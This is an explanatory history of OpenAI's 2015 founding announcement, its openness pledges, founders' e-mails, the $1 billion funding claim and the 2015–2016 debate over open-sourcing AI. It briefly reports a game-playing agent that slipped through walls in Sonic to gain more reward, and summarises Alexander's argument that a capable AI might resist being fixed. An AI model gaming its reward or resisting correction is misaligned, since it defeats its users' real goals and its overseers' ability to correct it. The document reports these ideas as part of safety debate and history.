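# OpenAI's founding announcement and its early promises of openness, 2015–2016

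## The announcement of 11 December 2015: what it said, how it was drafted and what was pledged

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence (AI) organisation, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit and announced itself on 11 December 2015 in a blog post titled "Introducing OpenAI". AI research was moving fast at the time because of deep learning, a decades-old technique in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a person has written. Within a few years it had become the leading method for recognising images and speech and for translating text. Large companies did much of the work. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) lists Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among them. Google also owned DeepMind, a London AI company it had bought in 2014.

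On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), e-mailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and wanted "someone other than Google" to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with about fifty of the best researchers and a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of e-mails released through Musk's later lawsuit and by OpenAI.

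Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers, told Fan (2015) in *Inside OpenAI* that Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had found them by asking around the field. Ilya Sutskever left Google to become research director. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. Nine donors backed the project: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Jessica Livingston of YC, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit offshoot of YC.

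### The text of the post

OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". OpenAI would decide for itself which way that was, so it could publish everything or nothing, provided it judged that choice the most beneficial. Within days, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of automation, asked "Who gets to define what the good outcome is?" (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI?*, 2015). Higginbotham complained on launch day that the project included nobody from government and no activists from communities that biased software had already treated unfairly.

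The famous second half of the goal sentence is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It means that OpenAI would not be under pressure to earn a return. It doesn't rule out earning money, and a US charity may sell things in any case. The post's brief explanation is that research free of financial obligations can "better focus on a positive human impact". Karpathy expanded on this to Fan, saying that if AI might one day become dangerous, it was not clear that anyone would want a big for-profit company to have a huge lead or a monopoly, because its incentives might not match what was good for people.

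The founders then wrote that they wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and, for the sake of liberty, to reach people widely and evenly. This describes a tool that many people use, rather than one very powerful system with a single owner. In June 2015, Altman had described individual empowerment to Musk as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". So the founders meant distribution partly as a safety measure, though they did not include that reasoning in the post.

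In a longer passage on the field's future, Brockman and Sutskever described existing systems as "impressive but narrow" and expected researchers to keep whittling away at the limits until, in the extreme case, machines matched people on virtually every intellectual task. They gave no date. They called the possible benefit of human-level AI hard to fathom and the possible damage equally hard to imagine if people "built or used" it incorrectly. That phrase covers both a system that goes wrong by itself and one that works as intended for somebody with bad aims. Their remedy was a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest, which the founders were "hoping to grow OpenAI into". The announcement did not include a safety research programme. Karpathy told Fan that month that the team was "not currently actively working on AI safety" and that most of its planned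 research looked conventional.

The sharing commitments take up two sentences, and their strength varies a good deal from clause to clause.

- Researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", in the form of papers, blog posts or code. This binds management to encourage. It obliges nobody to publish, and a researcher who released a paper and kept the code would be well within it.
- Patents "(if any) will be shared with the world". This is the firmest of the four, since it has a plain "will" and no room for discretion. It is also empty until OpenAI has a patent, and "shared" leaves the licence terms open.
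- "We'll freely collaborate with others across many institutions". Again there is a "will", but "freely" could mean readily, without charge or without restrictions, and nothing in the text picks one.
- OpenAI would "expect to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies". This is a forecast, and an easy one to overlook. From its first day OpenAI told readers that it foresaw putting technology into use alongside businesses.

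The post does not use the term "open source", meaning software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, and the word "open" appears only in the organisation's name. Reporters went further than the post. Higginbotham wrote that any advances "will be made publicly available", which presented as a guarantee something the post only encouraged, and The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) had "Open-sourcing AI development" in its subheading. They had some basis for this, as Altman himself had spoken of open source in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy.

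### The drafting

The announcement left out some of what the founders had agreed privately. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", with five people deciding the unclear cases: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He also expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk answered, "Agree on all". On 20 November, in an e-mail that OpenAI later published, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to it. The announcement three weeks later encouraged publication and did not mention any planned restriction.

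Even the nonprofit form was still in question. Musk replied the same day that the structure did not seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the post on 22 November. He mainly wanted it to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and he hoped to enter the field as a neutral group that talked about humanity winning rather than any particular company. Musk wanted the text to focus less on YC and more on the general public, because he saw great value in "having the public root for us to succeed". He suggested adding a link at the end to a longer, more technical version for recruits.

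By 8 December Musk had changed his emphasis, writing to Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. He was "not sure Greg totally gets that", even though Brockman had been the one arguing for researchers as the audience. Musk thought the opening mattered most, since everyone would read it and the press would mostly quote it, and he sent a draft of it at 9:29 that morning. Altman replied with a revision 65 minutes later. The table shows both drafts, as they appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, beside the text in the launch-day copies.

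| Subject | Musk's draft, 8 December | Altman's draft, 8 December | Published, 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | the same words | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Impact | nothing | "the maximal positive human impact" | "a positive human impact" |
| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
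| Concentrated power | "not overly concentrated" | "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | nothing |
| Direction | "the future desired by the sum of humanity" | nothing | nothing |
| Warning to recruits | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" | the same words | "the work is difficult" |

The third row is the most important for the question of openness. Musk called dissemination the "underlying philosophy of our company", and Altman described it as something the company could "focus on". In both drafts, OpenAI itself disseminates technology. The published sentence instead expresses a belief about how AI should be distributed, without saying who will distribute it. It also adds the word "evenly", which keeps the concern about concentrated power in a milder, positive form but drops the mention of the few who might hold that power. Either draft would have given stronger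 grounds than the post for holding OpenAI to giving its technology away.

Who made these changes between 8 and 11 December, and why, is unknown. The released e-mails from those days have no discussion of them.

On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team the next day, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that the founding team members were first offered $175,000 each and that OpenAI added $100,000 the day after the launch. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which summarises OpenAI's tax return for 2016, lists Sutskever's pay for that year as $1.9 million.

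### "As is possible safely"

The announcement's sentence about distributing AI exists in two versions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, put a copy online on 11 December. In that copy, *OpenAI Announced*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015), a second full copy that the blogger Patrick Durusau posted at 11:55 that night, ends the sentence with the same four words. So does MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, published the next day. On OpenAI's own page, as stored in 2026, the sentence ends "as possible", without "safely".

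The short form is old, though. It appears in *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay of 17 December 2015, which criticised OpenAI's plan. Alexander later revised the essay, but an earlier text, which survives in a repost with the original date, also quotes "as possible". The Kurzweil Library's news item, dated 11 December, has the short form too.

OpenAI may therefore have edited its page within hours or days of the launch. The two writers may also have tidied the phrase themselves, which is plausible because "as is possible safely" is clumsy English and most people would type "as possible" from memory. Both also spliced their quotations. Alexander joined the end of this sentence to the goal sentence with an ellipsis, and The Kurzweil Library joined it to a phrase from much further down the post, in the wrong order. Neither quotation is good evidence of what appeared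 on OpenAI's site, and only a dated capture of the page from that week could settle the question. OpenAI has made other small changes to the page since the launch. The launch-day copies end with the Twitter name @open_ai and an e-mail address, while the stored page has @OpenAI and no address. "Safely" could have been removed in routine editing or deliberately, and there is no evidence of a motive either way.

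The loss of "safely" changes what OpenAI told the public more than what it could do. With the word, the founders told readers that safety limited how widely AI should spread. Without it, the only stated limit is feasibility, and readers have to infer any others. The word never applied to the later clause about publishing, and the goal sentence already left OpenAI free to withhold something it thought harmful. But its absence makes the announcement look more recklessly open than the version people first copied, and further from the view Sutskever expressed privately in a January 2016 e-mail, that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI.

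The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* reports that, about ten years later, OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return for 2024. That statement is a different sentence in a different document, so the change has no bearing on the text of the blog post.

### The billion dollars

According to OpenAI (2024), Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote in his comments of 22 November that the figure had to be much bigger "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and that OpenAI should announce a $1 billion funding commitment. He added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The Kurzweil Library noted that Toyota had also recently announced $1 billion, over five years, for AI and robotics research with Stanford and MIT.

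Following Musk's advice, the post said that "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion", and added that OpenAI expected "to only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". Most press accounts repeated the figure, and Higginbotham called it "the $1 billion donated". That figure can be checked against the nonprofit's tax returns. The amounts below are from ProPublica, in millions of dollars, with a running total added.

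| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Contributions to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 47.0 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 96.9 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 130.5 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 133.2 |
| 2021 | 0.003 | 1.4 | 133.2 |

In its first two full years OpenAI took in $47 million, or 4.7% of the announced sum, and spent about $40 million. The caveat was therefore honest and quite accurate as a forecast. Contributions fell far short of the pledge, however, reaching only about 13% of $1 billion by the end of 2021. They did not pass even the original $100 million target until 2019, when OpenAI opened a for-profit arm to bring in investors, and then they almost stopped.

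TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) traced where the money came from. In 2016 the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to YC.org, a nonprofit associated with Altman, which passed $10 million on to OpenAI because OpenAI's own tax exemption was late. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgave the loan with interest, a gift of $3,784,637. Together these come to $13,784,637, exactly the total contributions recorded for 2016, so all the recorded contributions in OpenAI's first year came from its two co-chairs, despite the $1 billion pledged. Altman's loan may have been meant to be larger. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's application for tax exemption put it at $10 million.

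Contributions from the other seven named backers are harder to trace. TechCrunch found that YC Research gave nothing, and found no record of a gift from Thiel. Hoffman's foundation gave about $6 million, some of it through YC. Amazon and Microsoft, which was not on the list, together supplied at least $800,000 in cloud computing. Infosys confirmed a donation without naming an amount, and OpenAI would not discuss donations from Brockman or Livingston. Some of the largest later gifts came from donors outside the founding list, including $30 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

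The post gives no breakdown by donor, no timetable and no conditions, so "committed" could have meant signed pledges over many years, spoken assurances, or a ceiling that each donor might or might not reach. It cannot have meant money in hand, because OpenAI's registration as a charity in California lists 7 January 2016, almost four weeks after the announcement, as the date it first received any assets. It probably did not mean an unconditional legal promise either. US accounting rules generally have a charity record such a promise as an asset when the donor makes it, and OpenAI's total assets at the end of 2016 were $2.7 million. The founders could also use the word informally in their e-mails. About an hour before the post went up, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and Altman replied, "yes committed committed. just gave his word."

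Musk's private offer to cover any shortfall is the only commitment known to have backed the full $1 billion. OpenAI later counted under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else, so reaching the full sum would have required about $900 million from him. Musk said in March 2023 that he had given $100 million, and two months later put the figure at around $50 million. TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him with confidence and put the most he could have given at $57.4 million. In April 2026, he testified in a suit against OpenAI, which a jury later rejected, that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported. Bloomberg described the billion as Musk's own pledge, whereas the post credits it to the funders together. "I did say that I would commit up to a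 billion dollars, yes," Musk testified, as quoted in The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*. He said he gave less because he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders from around 2017. OpenAI says he withheld money late that year while negotiating for control of a planned for-profit company, and that Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries.

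## What "open" meant: the dispute of December 2015 to March 2016

In his and Musk's launch-day interview with Steven Levy, Altman promised much more openness than the announcement, which had only encouraged researchers to publish. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it to, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" instead of by Google alone. He said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that people who adapted the work would not have to share what they made from it. Scott Alexander quoted long stretches of the interview on Slate Star Codex.

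Those terms resemble a permissive software licence, which lets a company improve published code and keep the improvements to itself. Google could therefore have built on OpenAI's work in private. Altman was also answering a question about machines cleverer than people, so his promise covered the most powerful systems OpenAI might ever build, and he attached no safety condition to it.

Musk told Levy the choice was between many AIs and a small number. "We think probably many is good", he said, especially if each AI extended some person's will. Levy asked whether this would empower "Dr. Evil". Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly stronger than everything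 else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

This balance-of-power argument works only if the many AIs are roughly equal in strength and their owners can control them, and Altman did not argue for either condition.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander's essay of 17 December attacked both. It begins with an imaginary history set in the 1920s, in which worried elites fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but the bomb usually explodes during construction if the builder makes a mistake, and everyone is dead within a week.

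Alexander thought Levy had asked about the wrong villain. If anybody could control the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that would already be better than he expected. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and does not think about the danger.

1. Skipping the safety work saves time, so if both know the same things, Dr. Amoral wins.
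2. Dr. Good can win only with a head start. Alexander had hoped for one, because the best researchers might see the danger and join the careful side.
3. If Dr. Good publishes every discovery, Dr. Amoral gets each one at once and the head start disappears.
4. Dr. Amoral can then switch on a system that Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

The danger is greatest in a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to far beyond human ability too fast for people to react. Alexander thought this plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but those hominids needed only tens of thousands of years to reach nuclear weapons. He concluded that nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter lie within a narrow band, and that developers who knew the basic principles might cross it just by simulating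 more neurons. Giving everyone an AI would then have little point, because the useful stage would end almost immediately. The evolutionary comparison is weaker than it looks, because people changed little biologically between the spear and the bomb, and most of the gain in ability came from knowledge they accumulated and passed on.

He also relied on the control problem, the difficulty of making an AI do what its designers intend. He noted that Google Maps still sometimes sent drivers over cliffs, despite years of work by excellent engineers and daily use by tens of millions of people. Google can fix errors in its maps, but he argued that a much more capable system might resist being fixed, so developers would need to test it while it was still weak. Open release would take away the time to do that.

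Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed controllable. His objection also assumes that safe AI takes longer to build than unsafe AI, that published results bring a careless developer close to a working system, and that this developer has the computers to run it. Finally, it assumes that a careful team would lead if everybody kept their work secret, which Musk doubted. He regarded DeepMind as the leader, and in February 2016 wrote to Brockman that its winning would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

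Alexander thought governments could break up or regulate the kind of monopoly that the founders feared. He thought an AI could overpower a government only in a hard takeoff, by improving too fast for officials to notice. If such an AI still obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil really would be a threat, and OpenAI should not be giving him its research. At the end he hoped that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". He did not know that Altman had planned one, a board vote, four weeks earlier.

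### Hibbard's defence of transparency

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied to Alexander on 16 March 2016, denying that a hard takeoff was likely. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that only a few institutions would have enough computing power for the first human-level AI, and that the winner of the race would already be using it efficiently, so neither computing power nor efficiency could then rise sharply again. He added that intelligence also depends on knowledge, which a system has to gather by interacting with the world. Hibbard also doubted that adding neurons was as easy as Alexander made it sound. Neurons in large mammal brains are about as few steps apart as those in small ones, but only because each neuron has more connections, so the wiring gets harder as the brain grows.

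He accepted that open code might help Dr. Amoral, but argued that a project needing so much hardware and so much contact with the world would be hard to hide, and that governments could find and stop it if public opinion demanded it. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good, citing Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. He most feared AI that quietly persuades people, in ordinary conversation, on behalf of paying clients.

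Unlike Altman, Hibbard expected a few large AIs to dominate, because intelligence earns money, which buys more intelligence. He saw openness as a means of oversight. That is a weaker reason for releasing code to everyone than it may seem, since a regulator could have caught Volkswagen by inspecting its software in confidence. His plan also requires governments everywhere to act in time.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

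Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander had recommended, published a longer analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), which distinguished several kinds of openness. A laboratory can share its science and code, its data, its safety techniques, what it knows about its systems' abilities, or its goals and governance, and it can share a lot of one and little of another. Bostrom noted that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. OpenAI was therefore less unusual in practice than its name implied.

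Bostrom favoured almost every kind of openness in the near term. Free papers and code would let more people use existing techniques at little cost, though the gain would be small because so much was already public. The effect on progress over a somewhat longer period was harder to predict. A general rule against keeping discoveries secret might lead companies to invest less, but a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up the field.

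Bostrom thought that sharing science and code close to the arrival of advanced AI would make the race tighter. A developer with a long lead could take six more months to build and test a safety mechanism after the rest of the system worked, but in a close race that delay would let somebody less careful finish first. A safety measure that made the system a hundred times slower would cause the same problem. But wide access also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. That was Musk's aim, and Bostrom quoted him telling Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

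Bostrom's tentative verdict depended on whose interests count. He thought someone who cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to want faster progress and wide sharing. But he judged a tighter race to be harmful overall if future generations count equally, because the greatest worry is then human extinction and comparable disasters.

He also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. Laboratories that all build on the same published code may produce AIs with the same flaw. Competing AIs also would not have to take humanity's side, and he pointed out that competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species.

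Bostrom viewed other kinds of openness more favorably. He considered sharing safety techniques plainly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance because it builds trust between rivals. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare but might also intensify the race. A laboratory could therefore stop releasing code and still be open in ways that he valued more.

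Bostrom considered the option of starting open and closing later, which is attractive because early results would have spread by the critical time anyway. But he wrote that openness a laboratory can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment". Rivals have less reason to cut corners on safety if they expect a share of the winner's gains, and they will expect a share only if they believe the promise of openness.

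A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which cites both Alexander and Bostrom, added that a strong competitor to DeepMind would pressure both laboratories to hurry, whatever they published. Its author still thought it better to share research that was far from superintelligence than to withhold it, and thought OpenAI's research was more likely to be of that kind.

### Sutskever's e-mail and Musk's reply

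OpenAI's research director had already chosen the option Bostrom described. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, unnamed in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, wrote to Musk about the interviews in which he, Altman and their colleagues had been "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". The writer warned that open sourcing would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

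Sutskever replied 48 minutes later and offered no counter-argument. He accurately summarised Alexander's case that, if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

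Musk answered within five minutes. His reply was "Yup", according to OpenAI, which released the exchange in March 2024 to show that he had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The exchange shows that he heard the plan and raised no objection. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim on Twitter in February 2023, quoted by Fortune (2023), that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was created as open source. But a one-word answer to several claims is weak evidence of how carefully he had considered each of them. The only reason Sutskever gave for becoming less open was the danger of a takeoff. He did not mention protecting revenue or staying ahead of competitors.

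His remark about recruitment is awkward for OpenAI, because the founders had publicly presented openness as a way to stop anyone from gaining too much power. OpenAI's 2024 summary ends its quotation from the e-mail just before that remark. Recruitment is an ordinary motive for publishing, but it weakens once a laboratory can hire without publishing. Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publishing builds their reputations. Later in 2016 Brockman, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that publication helped industry laboratories to "attract top scientists", though he did not give this as OpenAI's own reason.

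### What the founders told the public

On 9 January, a week after the e-mail, seven members of the team answered questions on the discussion site Reddit, and Futurism published a selection. Sutskever explained the name in much the same words he had used to Musk, saying that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI. He said that for the moment this meant publishing papers and code. If OpenAI made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". He also said that OpenAI would build up an ethics committee, which so far consisted of Musk and Altman.

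One user asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into conflict. Brockman said that only the mission was fixed: "Everything else is a tactic." He said safety would come first if the two could not be reconciled, and that OpenAI would be open about any change of approach unless disclosing it was unsafe. He added that on very rare occasions OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company, if the collaboration brought exceptional benefits to people outside it.

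In March a fact checker for the magazine Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk his proposed answer on 21 March. He wrote that giving the research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Either way, OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". The fact checker had also asked whether spreading the most sophisticated AI as widely as possible was humanity's best protection. Brockman repeated Altman's argument that many similar agents could restrain a bad one, but he would not claim to "have all the answers". Musk replied, "Sounds good". Brockman had written the answer for a journalist, so he was not trying to hide his reservation about sharing from the press, however much of it Wired printed.

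| Date | Who spoke, and to whom | Limit on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Altman to Musk, privately | What to open-source would be "an ongoing conversation" |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman to Musk, privately | The board must approve the release of dangerous technology |
| 11 December 2015 | The announcement, to the public | None on publishing; "safely" limits distribution in the launch-day copies |
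| 11 December 2015 | Altman to Levy, for publication | None |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman, privately | Less openness as AI gets closer |
| 9 January 2016 | Sutskever and Brockman, on Reddit | Care with dangerous discoveries; safety before openness |
| 21 March 2016 | Brockman, for Wired's fact checker | Possible delay in sharing dangerous technology |

The charge that the founders said one thing in public and another in private is accurate for the four weeks from the launch to the Reddit session. Altman is the clearest case. He planned to give the board a veto, and three weeks later he told Levy that all of OpenAI's work would be available. The rival claim, that openness was always conditional, is accurate about the founders' intentions from June 2015 onwards. But they first said so publicly in the Reddit session on 9 January, which many people who read the launch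 interview probably never saw.

The public version was still milder. The Reddit answers described a dangerous discovery as something that might happen "one day", whereas Sutskever had told his colleagues to expect less openness as a matter of course. He did not repeat that forecast or the point about recruitment in the published answers.

OpenAI moved closer to his private view on its "About" page, which survives in the grant files of its donor Open Philanthropy. The page is undated, but OpenAI then had a staff of 60, which suggests about 2017. OpenAI expected in the long term "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In 2015 the founders had wanted AI itself to be spread broadly and evenly, but the mission was now worded as spreading the benefits of AGI, which OpenAI could do without publishing anything. The page also contained a promise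 firmer than anything in the announcement: "We will not keep information private for private benefit".

### What became of the practice

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages until November. Fortune reported that OpenAI revealed little about how GPT-4 worked when it came out in March 2023. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI gave competition as a reason alongside safety, which is hard to reconcile with the promise on the "About" page.

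Early in 2025, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, but that changing course was not its highest priority. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Brockman described them as "complementary to the other products", according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI still keeps its strongest models closed. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said its Astra model needed stronger safeguards because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. Other leading developers also keep their strongest models closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the top four models on one index that month as closed and the next four as open.

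## The technical goals post of June 2016 and what OpenAI shared that year

On 20 June 2016, three months after Brockman drafted his answer for Wired, he, Sutskever, Altman and Musk signed a short post called "OpenAI technical goals". OpenAI (2016) said its mission was to "build safe AI" and to ensure that AI's benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Six months earlier, the founders had written of advancing digital intelligence, which a laboratory can do by helping others, but now OpenAI meant to build AI itself. The mission also now included safety, which the launch-day copies of the announcement had mentioned only as a limit on how widely AI should spread.

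Years before OpenAI had a product to protect, the founders also changed their goal from spreading AI itself to spreading its benefits, in line with how Sutskever had explained "Open" to Musk in January.

In the next sentence, the founders wrote that OpenAI was building AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "share our plans and capabilities along the way". This was also new, since they had promised nothing about plans in the announcement, though "want to" is a weaker commitment than "will". "Capabilities" is a vaguer term than "plans" and could mean the technology itself, but it more naturally means what the technology can do, which a laboratory can report without releasing its code. Bostrom had treated openness about capabilities and openness about science as separate choices for this reason.

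The June post doesn't mention that OpenAI was a nonprofit, and it has nothing about encouraging researchers to publish papers or code, sharing patents, or being free of the need for a financial return. Leaving these out of a short post about research didn't cancel them, and Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI later put the financial clause and the sentence about plans together in its tax returns.

None of the four numbered goals was a safety project, although OpenAI's website now files the post under "Safety". But some safety work began around then. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* lists a paper dated 21 June, by researchers with ties to OpenAI, on five practical problems behind accidents in machine learning. Dario Amodei joined in July to lead a safety team.

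### The living metric

The first goal was to measure progress. The founders admitted that defining a metric for intelligence was tricky, and proposed a "living metric" of how well an agent could achieve "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments".

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent, which is the program that makes the decisions, and an environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as the next screen, and a numerical reward. A run from a starting state to an end state is an episode. The aim is to get the highest average total reward per episode after as little practice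 as possible.

OpenAI planned to assemble the metric from games, robotics and language tasks in Gym, its toolkit of environments. The tasks would share a "unified action and observation space", meaning one format for what the agent sees and does. Without that, an agent that looks at screen images and presses buttons cannot attempt a task that supplies joint angles and requires motor forces.

The founders gave no formula. The following illustration uses invented numbers and one simple way of combining tasks. Points and metres don't add up, so the scorer first puts each result on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is some reference performance, such as a practised person's:

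task score = (agent − random) ÷ (reference − random)

| Invented task | Random | Reference | Agent | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game, points | 20 | 220 | 170 | 0.75 |
| Simulated walking robot, metres | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Typed instructions carried out, per 100 | 10 | 90 | 14 | 0.05 |

The agent's overall score is the average, 0.40. Suppose a second program gets 320 points in the racing game and does no better than random at the other tasks. Its task scores are 1.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.50, so it beats the first agent despite being good at only one task. If the scorer caps each task score at 1, the second program's average falls to 0.33 and it loses. A measure of general ability depends heavily on choices such as whether to cap scores, and the founders left those choices open.

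Calling the metric "living" meant that the set of tasks would change. In the illustration, adding a fourth task at which the first agent scores 0 would lower its average to 0.30, though the agent is no worse. Gym deals with this for single tasks by numbering versions. If OpenAI changes the task Cartpole-v0, the new version is named Cartpole-v1, and nobody should compare results across the two. An overall score would need similar version numbers.

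A harder problem is that a reward is only someone's attempt to express the user's intended goal in numbers. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) describes an agent playing the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* that discovered it could get a higher score by slipping through the walls of a level. This earned more reward, but it was probably a failure under the wording of the living metric, since whoever set the task presumably wanted the agent to play the level. The June safety paper also listed having the wrong objective as a source of accidents.

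The founders said they would keep the community updated on the metric. Timelines Wiki records no overall score for any agent in 2016.

### A robot, a language agent and a game player

OpenAI chose its other three goals for their potential to improve its results on the metric. The founders expected the projects to overlap enough that progress on one would help the others, and they wanted general learning algorithms more than solutions to the particular problems. They also set aside a significant part of their research for new ideas, because "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal".

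One goal was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. Techniques existed for particular chores, but the founders believed that learning algorithms could become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. In October 2016, researchers with ties to OpenAI published a method for transferring skills from simulation to a real robot. Their program predicted the state the simulated robot would reach next, then worked out which action would bring the real robot to that state. Later work of this kind produced Dactyl, a robot hand that trained in simulation and in 2019 solved a Rubik's Cube about 60% of the time.

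One goal was to build an agent that could understand language, carry out a complex task described in words, and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. The founders thought existing algorithms were promising for translation, parsing and answering questions. But they knew of none that could hold a conversation or fully understand a document, and they expected to need new "algorithms and paradigms". In August, the chipmaker Nvidia gave OpenAI a supercomputer, which it planned to use to train its AI on conversations from Reddit.

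OpenAI had far more success with this goal than with the other two. In April 2017 it found that a system trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews could also judge whether a review was favourable. It released the first GPT language model in 2018 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The early models learned from large amounts of text and relied little on the game-like environments used in the metric, so the founders were right that they would need a different approach.

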